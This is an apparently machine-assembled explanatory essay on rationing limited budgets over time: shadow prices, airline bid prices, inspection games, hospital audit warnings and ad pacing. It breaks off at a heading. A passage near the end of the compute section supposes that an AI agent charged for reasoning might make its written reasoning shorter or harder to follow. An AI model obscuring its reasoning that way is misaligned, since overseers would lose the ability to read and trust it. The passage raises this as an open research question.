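# Rationing a limited budget of compute or oversight over time when future demand is uncertain

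## Spend now or save for later: the problem and the shadow price

Rationing over time is the problem of spending a fixed budget on requests that arrive one after another, when someone must grant or refuse each request before seeing the next. Organisations face it with computing time, safety reviews, inspections and advertising money. For example, a reviewer can audit only two of four cases. One case arrives each day from Monday to Thursday, and the reviewer must audit it that day or not at all. Monday's case looks moderately serious. The reviewer could save the audit for a worse case on Thursday, but Thursday's case may not be worth auditing.

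The two audits are the reviewer's budget, the amount of a scarce resource available for one period. The four cases are the horizon, which is the time or number of requests left before the budget ends or is renewed. Audits are a stock here, since one not used on Monday is still available on Tuesday. The reviewer's working time is a flow, because the reviewer can't save an idle hour for later. The question of saving arises only with a stock, since current requests for a flow compete only with each other. Many real budgets combine the two. For example, a reviewer may have a monthly allowance of audits but limited hours each day to carry them out.

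### The recursion and the four-case example

Suppose the reviewer can put a number x on the value of auditing the case in hand, say the harm an audit would be expected to prevent, on a scale from 0 to 1. Write V(t,k) for the largest total value the reviewer can expect from t remaining cases with k audits left. When a case arrives, the reviewer can skip it and go on with t−1 cases and k audits, or audit it, collect x, and go on with t−1 cases and k−1 audits. Taking the better option each time, and averaging over the values the case might have, gives

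V(t,k) = E[max(V(t−1,k), x + V(t−1,k−1))]

where V is zero once no cases or no audits remain. Auditing is the better option exactly when x is at least V(t−1,k) − V(t−1,k−1). That difference is the shadow price, the value the reviewer should expect to lose later by using one more audit now. A rule that spends a unit only if its value now is at least the current shadow price is a threshold rule. Arlotto and Gurvich (2017), in *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem*, derive this rule for an employer who interviews candidates in turn and may hire a limited number of them. They show that the threshold depends only on the hires and the interviews still to come. How well the employer has done so far drops out of the calculation.

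Suppose the audit values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The recursion is then V(t,k) = V(t−1,k) + E[max(0, x−p)], where p is the shadow price and the last term equals (1−p)²/2. One audit is worth 0.5 with one case, 0.5 + 0.5²/2 = 0.625 with two cases, and 0.625 + 0.375²/2, or about 0.695, with three. Two audits are worth 1.0 with two cases, because the reviewer audits both, and about 1.195 with three. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the shadow prices.

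| Cases left, counting today's | Price with one audit left | Price with two left | Price with three left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.695 | 0.500 | 0.305 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The price falls from left to right because each further audit would go to a less valuable case than the one before. It rises up each column because more cases to come mean more chances of a good one. On the last day it is zero because unused audits expire, so any case is worth auditing. If the reviewer could carry an unused audit into the next month, the price on the last day would be the audit's value in that month. *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (Katriel, 2025) includes this as a "salvage value" for a seller with one asset and a deadline. With a carry-over value of 0.5, every price in the one-audit column rises to the price in the row above,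 so the reviewer should be choosier throughout.

Suppose the four cases are worth 0.55, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.80. On Monday the shadow price is 0.50, so the reviewer audits the first case. On Tuesday one audit is left for three cases and the price has risen to 0.625, so the reviewer skips the 0.60 case, even though it is worth more than the one audited on Monday. On Wednesday the price is back to 0.50, and the reviewer uses the last audit on the 0.90 case, for a total of 1.45. Someone who had seen all four values beforehand would have audited Wednesday's and Thursday's cases instead, for a total of 1.70.

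That second figure is the hindsight optimum, the best total the reviewer could have reached knowing every request in advance. The shortfall, here 0.25, is the regret. *Resource-Adaptive Stochastic Gradient Descent for Online Linear Programming without Re-solving* (2026) uses an even more generous benchmark, the best total possible when every request is known in advance and requests can also be granted in part.

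Averaged over all possible weeks, the threshold rule earns about 1.32 in the example, while auditing the first two cases regardless earns 1.00. The hindsight optimum averages 1.40, because the best of four uniform values is 0.8 on average and the next best 0.6. So the rule captures most of what foresight could add, at least when the reviewer knows how many cases will come and what they tend to be worth. A constant threshold achieves much of the same gain without recursion. The best one, about 0.38 on every day, earns roughly 1.26. It earns less than the threshold rule because it does not adjust to what has already happened, and it sometimes leaves an audit unused on Thursday.

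That last loss is small over four days but can become large over a long period. Arlotto and Gurvich compare rules that respond to the remaining budget with plans that fix the chance of accepting each kind of candidate in advance, even if those chances vary over time. When abilities come from a known, finite list, the best responsive rule has a regret below a fixed constant, however many candidates and hires there are. For budgets in a broad middle range, the best fixed plan has a regret that grows with the square root of the number of candidates, so a hundred times as many candidates means about ten times the regret. Fixed plans tend to accept too freely and run out early. The responsive rule they construct is much simpler than the full recursion because it depends only on the ratio of hires left to candidates left. The constant bound on the best responsive rule's regret depends on how rare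 the rarest ability is, and in one example the regret grows in inverse proportion to that ability's probability.

With a single audit and case values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, not knowing the future roughly doubles the average shortfall from a perfect 1 when there are many cases. Gnedin (2026), in *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution*, states the problem as one of accepting the smallest number. If we reverse it so that the aim is to audit the highest-value case, the best rule over n cases falls short of 1 by about 2/n on average when n is large, while a person with full foresight falls short by about 1/n. On average, the rule uses the audit about a third of the way through the period.

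A shortcut for estimating these prices is to simulate many possible futures, solve each as if it were known, and average what an extra audit would have added. *Learned spatial opportunity cost admission for ride-hailing with calibrated thresholds*, a 2026 paper on accepting ride requests, warns that this is a different approximation, because each solution uses information about later requests to decide on earlier ones. In the example, the shortcut prices the last audit at 0.75 when four cases are left, which is the average value of the best of the three cases to come. The correct price is 0.695, because the reviewer cannot be certain of picking the best of the three.

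### When the number of cases is uncertain

So far the reviewer knew that a case would come every day. Suppose instead that a case arrives each day with probability one half, independently of the other days. A case has come today, three days remain after today, and the reviewer has one audit left. Each later day now adds (1−V)²/4 to the value of the audit instead of (1−V)²/2, so the audit is worth 0.25 with one later day, 0.39 with two and 0.48 with three. The price of using it today therefore falls from about 0.70 to about 0.48. With two audits left, the price falls further, from 0.50 to about 0.21, because there may well be no later case for the second audit.

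Part of this fall comes from expecting fewer cases, an average of one and a half instead of three. But uncertainty lowers the price even when the average stays the same. Katriel finds an exact price for offers that arrive at random moments at a constant average rate. If values are uniform, anything left at the deadline is worthless, and m further offers are expected, the price is m/(m+2). For three expected offers that is 0.60, against 0.695 for three certain ones. The price is lower because the first future case adds 0.5 to the value of a saved audit, the next adds 0.125 and the one after that 0.07, so a shortage of cases reduces that value more than an equal surplus raises it. A reviewer who expects about three more cases but plans as if exactly three were certain will therefore save too much.

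Independent daily luck also has a much less realistic property. If the reviewer is sure that the daily chance of a case is one half, a busy start to the period is no guide to the rest of it, and the price changes only as audits are used and days pass. Now suppose the reviewer does not know whether the period is quiet, with a daily chance of one quarter, or busy, with a chance of three quarters, and at first thinks both equally likely. The average chance is still one half. As before, there is a case today, with three days to come and one audit left, but three earlier days have also passed. If cases came on all three, the reviewer should be almost certain that the period is busy, and the price of the audit is about 0.60. If none came, the price is about 0.32. The right threshold differs by a factor of nearly two, even though the budget and the days left are the same.

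A persistent surge therefore raises the price both by using up audits and by raising the forecast of future demand. Theforecast effect is easy to get wrong in practice because standard models of demand rule it out. McGill and van Ryzin (1999), in *Revenue Management*, a survey of how airlines control bookings, point out that under the usual model of independent arrivals, a fare class with a mean demand of 100 has a standard deviation of only 10. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.10, whereas airlines encountered ratios from 0.25 to over 1.0. Li, Rusmevichientong and Topaloglu (2024), in *Revenue Management with Calendar-Aware and Dependent Demands*, make the more general point that high volume and high variability cannot occur together when arrivals are independent. An airline may forecast 500 bookings in a week with a standard deviation of 250, but the independent model allows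 at most about 22.

Li and colleagues address this by letting the distribution of this week's demand depend on last week's. The decision-maker must then track last week's arrivals as well as the remaining capacity. The exact recursion soon becomes too large to compute, so they approximate it by planning on expected use of capacity, conditional on the previous week's demand. They prove that the resulting policy comes arbitrarily close to the best possible one as capacities and the number of weeks grow together. *A First-Order Learning Algorithm for Online Resource Allocation with Constant Regret*, published in 2026, also allows requests to depend on each other and gives its policy a forecast revised before every request. Its guarantee requires that forecast to be close to the truth in all but a bounded number of periods. Both methods can manage a surge in demand as long as someone monitors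 for it.

*On Bid-price Controls for Network Revenue Management* proves that the optimal shadow price is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one, even when demand depends arbitrarily on past demand. On the first day of the four-case example, the price is 0.50. By the next day it is 0.625 if the reviewer has audited and 0.375 if not, each with probability one half, so the expected price is still 0.50. Later days do not balance as exactly because the example has so few cases and allows only whole audits. The paper suggests using this property for monitoring. If the price climbs week after week, a manager should suspect that the forecast is too low, since a good forecast would have included the expected part of the climb in the price from the start.

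### From airline seats to bid prices

Airlines put the shadow price to practical use. In the early 1970s, some began selling discount fares to passengers who booked early, in the same cabin as full fares, and had to decide how many seats to hold back for late bookers. If they held back too few, they risked turning away full-fare passengers, and holding back too many risked empty seats. According to McGill and van Ryzin, Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC proposed in 1972 that an airline should accept discount bookings as long as their revenue exceeded the expected revenue of future full-fare bookings.

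In symbols, let f₁ be the full fare, f₂ the discount fare, D₁ the number of full-fare passengers still to come and s the number of seats left. Littlewood's rule, which *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) reads as an early shadow price, is to sell at the discount only if

f₂ ≥ f₁ × P(D₁ ≥ s)

If the discount fare is half the full fare, the airline should keep selling discount seats until the probability of filling all the remaining seats at full fare rises above one half. The right-hand side is the same difference as in the recursion. When only full-fare passengers are still to come, s seats are worth f₁ times the expected value of the smaller of D₁ and s, and removing one seat lowers this by f₁ times the probability that D₁ is at least s. Littlewood needed no recursion because he assumed that all discount passengers book before any full-fare ones, so the airline only has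 to decide when to stop selling discount seats.

Peter Belobaba extended the rule to several fare classes in 1987, with an approximation that was easy to run. Connecting flights were harder to handle because one passenger can take seats on two flights, so displacing that passenger affects both. Simpson in 1989 and Williamson in 1992 proposed setting a "bid price" for a seat on each flight and accepting a booking only if its fare covers the sum of the bid prices along the route. This was practical because comparing a fare with a short sum is very quick, and by the late 1990s a large reservations system had to answer about five thousand requests a second at peak times.

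However, adding up the prices is not always correct. Talluri and van Ryzin (1998), in *An Analysis of Bid-Price Controls for Network Revenue Management*, give an example with one seat left on each of two connecting flights and two periods in which to sell. In the last period, a passenger who will pay $500 for both flights appears with probability 0.8, so holding both seats until then is worth $400 on average. In the period before, the airline may meet either that kind of passenger or one who will pay $250 for a single flight. It should accept the $500 and refuse the $250. To refuse $250 on either flight, each price must be above $250, but to accept $500 for both, the two prices must add up to no more than $500, so no pair of prices works. The best bid-price policy earns $400 on average, while the best policy of any kind earns $440. Talluri and van Ryzin also prove that, with the right prices,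 bid-price control approaches the optimum as capacities and sales grow large. That result is least reassuring for a small resource, such as a small team of specialist reviewers.

### Why compute and oversight are harder than seats

An airline knows the fare before it accepts a booking, but a reviewer has to guess what an audit would find. If the four cases looked alike from outside, every rule that used both audits would earn 1.00, and the shadow price would add nothing. With partial information the recursion still works, as long as x is the expected value given what the reviewer can see, but poorer information leaves less to gain from waiting. Learning to guess better is also slow, because the reviewer usually doesn't find out what an audit would have found in a case that nobody audited. Airlines have a milder form of this problem. They know what a seat in a closed fare class would have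 sold for, but McGill and van Ryzin note that their booking records are censored, meaning that the records leave out the demand turned away after the class closed.

Cases also differ in how much of the budget they use. One audit may take an hour and another a week, and the length of a language model's answer is hard to know before the model has written it. Even when these amounts are known in advance, differences between them can disturb the orderly pattern in the table. Suppose the only valuable case still to come is certain to arrive and needs two audits. A reviewer with two audits left should save both, but a reviewer with one may as well spend it on anything, since one audit is not enough for that case. The shadow price therefore rises with the budget instead of falling. McGill and van Ryzin report a similar problem in airlines, where group bookings can break the steady relation between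 the price and the number of seats left. If the amount a case uses is known only after it has been spent, both sides of the comparison with the shadow price are guesses.

The most serious difference, in my reading of these models' assumptions, concerns the people on the other side of the rule.

The 2026 policy with constantly revised forecasts lets requests depend on each other, but *A First-Order Learning Algorithm for Online Resource Allocation with Constant Regret* still assumes that decisions do not affect the distribution of requests. That is reasonable for most airline passengers, who do not plan their travel around the number of protected seats, but much less so for someone with misconduct to hide. In the four-case example, a reviewer who has used both audits by Tuesday leaves Wednesday and Thursday unaudited, and anyone who can count the audits knows this. The shadow price then understates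 the value of a saved audit because it leaves out the misconduct that the possibility of an audit prevents.

An AI agent working on a long task faces these difficulties with several budgets at once. It can reason for longer before acting, call a tool such as a search engine or code interpreter, or ask a person to check its work, and each uses a limited resource. One proposal from the AI safety community treats these choices as a single allocation problem. At each step, a controller would consider the task's difficulty, the remaining budget and the level of risk, then choose the option that best balances expected reward against compute use, delay and a penalty for risky or unmonitored behaviour. In the terms used here, compute and human attention would each have a shadow price, and an agent would ask for help when the expected benefit was at least the shadow price of the reviewer's time.

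The proposal frames the problem but includes no algorithm or proof, and it has the same problem with adding up prices whenever a step needs both compute and a reviewer. A harder question, which nobody has yet settled, is what price to put on keeping an agent's written reasoning legible. People can oversee an agent with little effort only while that reasoning stays readable and honest, and an agent charged for every word of reasoning and every request for review has some incentive to make its reasoning shorter or harder to follow.

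## Hospital audits when misuse can be timed

Staff at a large hospital can open almost any patient's electronic record, because treatment often can't wait for permission. A few abuse this access to read about a neighbour, a colleague or a celebrity. The hospital's software flags suspicious accesses, but most turn out to be innocent, and auditors have time to investigate only a small share.

A threshold rule suits demand that does not react to it. But an employee who knows the rule can choose a record that falls just below the threshold, and if audits follow a fixed schedule, he can wait for a day without one. The auditor therefore has to partly randomize audits so that no moment is certain to be safe for misuse. It is hard to choose how likely an audit should be at each moment, given the budget and the time horizon.

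### Two days and one inspection

Research on this problem began with arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as products of an arms factory or tremors that might be nuclear tests. In a small version of the game, the inspector has one inspection for two days, and the other party may break the rules on one of those days or not at all. An inspection always uncovers a violation on the same day, and the other party sees whether the inspector came on day one. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none, and the other party scores the opposite.

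| Inspector's score | Violator acts on day one | Violator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect on day one | +1 | −1 |
| Save the inspection | −1 | 0 |

The right-hand column depends on what happens on day two. If the inspector has already used the inspection, the violator can act safely, and the inspector scores −1. If the inspector still has it, the violator does nothing. An inspector who always comes on day one therefore scores −1, and so does one who always waits for day two.

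If the inspector comes on day one with probability p, the inspector's average score is p − (1−p), or 2p − 1, against a violator who acts at once, and −p against one who waits. The violator will choose whichever is lower, so the inspector does best where the two are equal, at p = 1/3. The average score is then −1/3, which is called the value of the game. Tossing a fair coin would be worse, because the violator would wait and the inspector would average −1/2.

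The inspector should save the inspection more often than not, because having it still available on the last day prevents any violation, while using it on day one may find nothing and leave the next day unprotected. Inspecting on day one when there is no violation lowers the value of what remains from 0 to −1, so the inspection's shadow price is 1.

The same reasoning works backwards from the last day for any number of days n and inspections m. Writing v(n,m) for the value of the game,

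v(n,m) = [v(n−1,m) + v(n−1,m−1)] / [2 + v(n−1,m) − v(n−1,m−1)]

where v is −1 once no inspections are left and 0 once there are enough for every remaining day. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, restate a theorem that gives the inspection probability directly. If we rescale the scores so that a missed violation counts 0, no violation ½ and a caught one 1, the right probability of inspecting today equals the value of the game. On the original scale, that is (1 + v(n,m))/2.

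Applied to the reviewer with two audits for four days, the formula gives these probabilities of auditing today.

| Days left, counting today | One audit left | Two left | Three left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one audit left for four days, the reviewer uses it on each of the first three days with probability 1/5 and on the last day with probability 2/5. Unlike the threshold rule, this table does not depend on how serious each day's case looks, because the days are identical until the violator chooses one. The reviewer's average score is −1 with no audits, −0.60 with one, −0.27 with two and −0.07 with three, so each further audit still adds less than the one before.

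### Undetected violations and announced odds

After a day without an inspection, a real inspector usually doesn't know whether a violation took place, but the recursion appears to need this information. In the game above this doesn't matter, because the violator acts only once and a missed violation leaves nothing more to protect. But a thief might take nuclear material several times and gain the most from the theft that completes a bomb. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) is motivated by this case and lets the violator act repeatedly, gaining a different amount each time, until an inspection catches him.

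The best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many violations are intended or what each is worth, so an inspector can follow them without knowing what has gone undetected. Von Stengel proves that this holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what it would have gained. If every offence carried the same fine, for example, the best probability would depend on how much the violator had already taken. If getting caught ends the game but brings no penalty, the inspector should make every possible set of inspection days equally likely.

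The answer does change if the game continues after the violator is caught. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a firm that has a truckload of toxic waste each day. It can dump the waste in the river for free unless an inspector is watching, in which case it pays a fine. Legal disposal costs half as much as the fine. With one inspection for 20 days, the inspector should use it on the first day with probability one half. In Dresher's game with the same budget and horizon, the probability would be only 1 in 21. The probability is higher here because the firm has a new load every day, so dumping today doesn't change what it can do tomorrow. The inspector only has to make today's dumping as costly on average as legal disposal.

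All these calculations treat the inspector's loss as the violator's gain. In practice both sides usually prefer no violation to a caught one, because even a caught violation means inspections failed to prevent it. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, analysed such a case and also let the inspector announce the odds of an inspection in advance. The other party cannot openly threaten a violation, because it has promised to obey.

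A binding announcement can have a large effect. Suppose, in the two-day game, that the inspector loses 0.5 and the violator loses 1 when a violation is caught. Without the announcement, the inspector still inspects on day one with probability 1/3, but the violator acts on day one with probability 2/3. The chance of a violation over the two days is 7/9, and the inspector's average loss is 2/3. If the inspector publicly commits to the same 1/3, the violator obeys on day one and acts on day two only if the inspection has already been used. The chance of a violation and the inspector's average loss both fall to 1/3. At exactly 1/3 the violator is indifferent between acting on day one and waiting, but the inspector can make waiting the better choice by committing to a slightly higher probability.

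Von Stengel extends this result to repeated violations, where the violator obeys as long as inspections remain. However, an inspector who expects obedience on day one would rather save the inspection, and a violator who realised this would no longer obey, so the announcement works only if the inspector cannot back out. Von Stengel describes the commitment as spinning a roulette wheel each day to decide whether to inspect, with odds that the violator can verify.

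### Warning employees before they open a record

*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) applies the same kind of commitment to record audits at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. When an employee's request sets off an alert, the system can warn the employee that the access may be investigated and ask whether to proceed. At the end of the day, auditors investigate some of the alerts. For each alert, the hospital must therefore decide whether to warn the employee immediately and with what probability to audit the alert later.

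The system recalculates at every alert. It splits the remaining budget among the types of alert, then divides each type's share by the number of such alerts still to come, which it estimates from earlier days. The result is approximately the probability of auditing an alert of that type. For example, if the share is 20 audits and an estimated 200 alerts remain, the probability is about 0.10. Yan and colleagues assume that an attacker knows these probabilities and will choose the type that benefits him most, so the system looks for the split that leaves the hospital best off given that choice.

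The system then uses warnings to divide that risk unevenly. For alerts about employees who share a last name with the patient, Yan and colleagues assume that an attacker gains 400 if the hospital doesn't audit the access and loses 2,000 if it does. The hospital loses 400 without an audit and gains 100 with one. An attacker who sees a warning will give up if he thinks the chance of an audit is at least one in six, because he then no longer expects to gain from the attack. With an overall audit probability of 0.10, the hospital can therefore warn 60% of these employees, audit one in six of those it warns, and audit none of the others.

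An attacker now has a 60% chance of seeing a warning and giving up, in which case the hospital loses nothing, and a 40% chance of getting through. The hospital's expected loss from an attack is 0.4 × 400, or 160. Without warnings, the attacker would always go ahead and the expected loss would be 350. The table shows the same calculation for other budgets, leaving out the effect on legitimate users.

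| Overall chance of an audit | Chance of a warning | Expected loss without warnings | Expected loss with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 30% | 375 | 280 |
| 0.10 | 60% | 350 | 160 |
| 0.15 | 90% | 325 | 40 |

Yan and colleagues prove that the best policy with warnings audits each type of alert with the same overall probability as the best policy without them. The hospital gains without doing more audits because a warning tells the attacker about the risk while he can still turn back. In this example, one audit in reserve supports six warnings, so during the day the system deducts one sixth of an audit from the remaining budget for each warning and nothing for each silent alert. A run of warnings will therefore lower the audit probabilities for later alerts unless the expected number of those alerts falls as quickly.

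Yan and colleagues tested the method on the hospital's logs for 56 working days in 2017, which held about 10.75 million accesses and over 26,000 alerts. The alerts fell into seven types, based on whether the employee and patient shared a last name, a department or an address, or lived within half a mile of each other. There were about 460 alerts a day, and the researchers tested daily budgets of 30, 50 and 70 audits. For each of 15 test days, they forecast the alerts from the 41 working days before it. They compared the method with two policies that gave no warnings. One kept the same audit probabilities all day, and the other updated them at each alert.

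These two policies performed about equally well, so adjusting the probabilities during the day brought little benefit by itself. Adding warnings improved the auditor's expected score over the updating policy by 16% with 30 audits, 47% with 50 and 77% with 70. As in the table, the gain grows with the budget because more audits can support more warnings. Under the least favourable assumptions Yan and colleagues tried, the gains were 3%, 31% and 62%. These percentages describe a modelled score, with payoffs based on an expert's judgement and a hypothetical attacker. The experiment did not measure how much real misuse the warnings would prevent.

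### The cost to legitimate users

Some legitimate users also give up when they see a warning. In three months of the hospital's records, from a simpler warning system, 18.6% of warned users gave up. A doctor who gives up may lose only a moment, or may go without information needed to treat a patient. Yan and colleagues tried penalties of 1, 5 and 10 for each legitimate user who gives up, on a scale where missing a case of same-name misuse has a penalty of 400. They acknowledged that no perfect measure exists.

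Whether warnings are worthwhile depends on how much the hospital loses when a legitimate user gives up. In the example with 200 alerts to come and warnings on 60% of them, about 22 legitimate users would give up. Warnings reduce the expected loss from an attack by 190, so they are worthwhile only if each of those users costs the hospital less than about 8.5, which is within the range that Yan and colleagues tested. Their average gains remain positive even at a cost of 10, partly because other types of alert are rarer and have more at stake. They also prove that if the cost is high enough, the best policy gives no warnings at all. The hospital could lower the cost by training staff to carry on when their access is proper. In one set of tests with a budget of 50, a 90% cut in the share of legitimate users who give up improved the auditor's average score from −209 to −181.

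An attacker could also exploit the warnings by giving up whenever he sees one and trying again until he doesn't, since under many payoffs the best policy never audits an alert that came without a warning. Yan and colleagues answer that this pattern of quitting and returning identifies him, and they set aside 1% or 5% of the budget to investigate repeated requests. With 50 audits a day, 1% is half an audit, which may be too little if legitimate users who were put off by a warning often return for the record they needed.

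The end of the day is another weak point. As the expected number of alerts approaches zero, the calculation spends the remaining budget, which may leave nothing for auditing someone who waits until late evening. The system therefore stops reducing its forecast once few alerts remain, which slows spending and keeps some budget in reserve. The last day of Dresher's game requires the same precaution.

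### If the attacker does not behave as assumed

Yan and colleagues list among their work's limitations the assumptions that there is a single, perfectly rational attacker and that the auditor knows exactly what the attacker stands to gain and lose. If an employee would risk a one-in-six chance of an audit but not a one-in-four chance, auditing one in six of the people warned would not deter him. The auditor could warn fewer people and audit a larger share of them, but would have to know that this was necessary.

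*Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games* (2022), a later paper on audits with warnings, drops the assumption that the attacker is perfectly informed and responds in the best possible way. It uses the zero-determinant strategy, a technique from the theory of repeated games that lets one player control the other's average payoff whatever the other does. The defender can then limit the attacker's gain without predicting his behaviour. This is a safer aim when the attacker is hard to understand, though limiting his gain may not minimise harm to patients.

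An auditor can also learn from experience. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the auditor does not know the mix of people under audit, which may change every round. Because a limited set of candidate policies stays the same whatever the mix, the auditor can try them out and favour those that do well. The auditor's regret, measured against the best policy in hindsight, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

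How fast an auditor can learn also depends on how much the people under audit differ. According to *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds if, for each kind of cheating, a single unknown audit rate is enough to deter everyone. If people's temptations vary smoothly, regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If temptations cluster at a few levels, it can grow with the two-thirds power, because the auditor has to locate each audit rate at which a whole group stops cheating at once. Over 1,000 rounds, ignoring constants, regret would be about 32 in the smooth case and 100 in the clustered case. A hospital where serious misuse is rare might need a very long time to learn which audit rates deter it.

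Forecasts of alerts are easier to check than attackers' motives. Yan and colleagues assume that the number of future alerts follows a Poisson distribution, which treats each alert as independent of earlier ones. Their data fit this assumption fairly well for most alert types. But alerts about neighbours averaged 140 a day with a standard deviation of 23, about twice the standard deviation the model implies. As with airline bookings, a busy morning may mean a busy afternoon, and a forecast that ignores this will make the audit probability too high early in the day. The tests also left out weekends and holidays, when staff use the records differently.

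The most awkward assumption is that the auditor will keep to the announced policy. In the same-name example, a rational attacker gives up after any warning, so everyone who proceeds after one is innocent. The attacker proceeds only when there is no warning, and the auditor never investigates those cases, so an auditor who followed the policy would catch nobody. By the end of the day, investigating the warned cases would look like a waste of time, and a manager who judged the audit team by the number of breaches it found would want to redirect it. If employees came to expect that, the warnings would stop deterring attackers. The hospital therefore needs a way to commit itself to the policy, such as a random draw that the audit team cannot override.

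An auditor can choose cases at random and still use what it knows about each one. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a regulator who gives out carbon permits and can audit only some of the firms that apply. Every firm wants as many permits as possible, and only the firm knows how many it ought to have. The best policy sets a cutoff for each firm. A firm that asks for less than its cutoff receives the cutoff amount without an audit, while firms that ask for more go into a pool for random audits. Honest firms in the pool receive their full request if audited and less if not, which discourages exaggeration even when there is no audit. The regulator may leave audits unused when few firms ask for more than their cutoff, because auditing the rest would achieve nothing. The model has only one round of requests, so it does not cover how many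 audits to save for later.

Sampling AI chips under an arms-control style agreement would raise a similar problem. Suppose a country declares 10,000 chips and diverts 50 of them to a prohibited use, and inspectors can recognise a diverted chip whenever they examine one. A random sample of 100 chips would have about a 40% chance of including at least one diverted chip. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 580. These figures assume that the list of chips is complete and that the country cannot swap chips after learning which ones the inspectors have chosen. Dresher warned in 1962 that the inspected party may tamper with the population before the inspector samples it.

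## Advertising budgets paced by an automatic price

An online advertiser usually sets a daily budget and lets software bid on its behalf. Each time a suitable user opens a web page, the platform auctions the advertising space, and the software has a few milliseconds to choose a bid. The problem is easier than the hospital's in that users aren't trying to outwait the budget, but the number and cost of the day's good opportunities are unknown when bidding starts. The reviewer in the four-case example knew what cases tended to be worth and could calculate every shadow price in advance, whereas the software has to estimate the price while it spends.

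Adjusting the rate of spending so that the budget lasts is called pacing. One simple way to do it is dual descent, which Lu, Balseiro and Mirrokni (2020) analyse in *Dual Mirror Descent for Online Allocation Problems*. The software keeps a price for each dollar of budget and buys an opportunity only if its value is at least the price times the cost. After every auction, whether or not it has bought anything, it updates the price:

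new price = max(0, old price + step size × (spending − target spending))

The target is the budget divided by the number of auctions. Suppose the price is 0.50, the step size is 0.10 and the target is $1. An opportunity worth 2 costs $3. Since 2 is more than 0.50 × 3, the software buys it, and the price rises to 0.50 + 0.10 × (3 − 1) = 0.70. The software would now skip an identical opportunity, because 0.70 × 3 is 2.10, which is more than 2. Each skip lowers the price by 0.10. If every opportunity were like this one, the software would soon settle into buying one in three, spending the target of $1 per auction on average.

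In a real auction the software doesn't know the cost before it bids. Many platforms have used second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the highest rival bid. The software can then bid the value divided by the price, so that it wins only when the cost passes the test. At a price of 0.50, it would bid $4 for an opportunity worth $2, which makes sense only if the advertiser has no other use for the budget and wants to maximise total value. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2023) describes this aim as popular in online advertising. An advertiser that can keep unspent money should count the dollar itself as well as its shadow price, and so bid the value divided by one plus the price, which is $1.33 here.

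The updates push the price towards a level at which average spending equals the target. To see why that is a good price, define for any price p

D(p) = E[max(0, value − p × cost)] + p × target

Nobody can earn more than D(p) per auction on average, even with perfect foresight. The value of any purchase is (value − p × cost) plus p × cost. The first part is at most max(0, value − p × cost), and the second parts add up to at most p times the budget. The lowest value of D(p) gives the tightest limit, and the slope of D at p is the target minus expected spending. Each update therefore takes a small step down this slope, using the spending in one auction as a rough estimate of expected spending. Mathematicians call the search for the lowest D(p) the dual of the original problem, hence the method's name.

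Lu and colleagues also cover a version that multiplies the price instead of adding to it. In the example, the price would rise from 0.50 to 0.50 × e^(0.10 × 2), or about 0.61.

### Regret when auctions are independent draws

Dual descent's average regret across all possible days depends on the step size, because small steps adjust the price too slowly and large steps adjust it too much.

A price that adjusts slowly can let the budget run out early. If the price never touches zero, it equals the starting price plus the step size times total overspending so far. Suppose no opportunity is worth more than 5 and the target is $1 per auction. Once the price is above 5, any purchase that passes the test costs less than $1, so the price falls again. With a starting price of zero and a step size of 0.01, overspending can't exceed about $500, so the budget can't run out more than about 500 auctions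 before the end. A step size of 0.001 raises that limit to about 5,000 auctions.

A large step prevents this but makes the price jump after every expensive purchase, even when the expense was due to chance. Lu and colleagues prove that the loss per auction from these jumps is at most proportional to the step size. The table shows how the two losses add up over 10,000 auctions, ignoring constants.

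| Step size | Loss from slow adjustment | Loss from overreaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

For T auctions, the best step size is proportional to 1/√T, and the regret grows with √T. Some earlier methods used the first part of the day to estimate a price and then kept it fixed, and their regret grew with T^(2/3). For 10,000 auctions, T^(2/3) is about 464, while √T is 100. *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (2025) suggests changing the step size during the day, with large steps after large and persistent errors and small steps near the target, but leaves the design to future work.

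No method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T for every distribution, even if it knows the distribution. Lu and colleagues take the proof from Arlotto and Gurvich. It uses three kinds of request, one of which has a probability of about 1/√T. Regret is large because that kind is so rare, as in the hiring problem.

The guarantee assumes that every auction is drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. It also assumes that values and costs have upper limits, that the software can always buy nothing, and that the budget grows in proportion to the number of auctions. Lu and colleagues allow an opportunity's value to be related to rival bids, which matters because rivals tend to want the same users. An earlier analysis of the same kind of bidding assumed that value and rival bids were independent.

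Lu and colleagues also simulated a related problem, in which a publisher divides advertising space among 12 advertisers. Over 2,500 trials, regret grew with √T as predicted. They drew the simulated requests at random from a fixed set, so the simulation could not show what happens when demand changes during the day.

Rivals who use pacing software can also violate the independence assumption, because their bids respond to past auctions. Balseiro and colleagues describe a result showing that when all advertisers use a similar algorithm, the total value they obtain, counting each advertiser's value only up to its budget, is on average at least half the best achievable. Guaranteeing low regret for each advertiser is harder and generally requires strong assumptions about how spending responds to prices.

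### When tomorrow could bring anything

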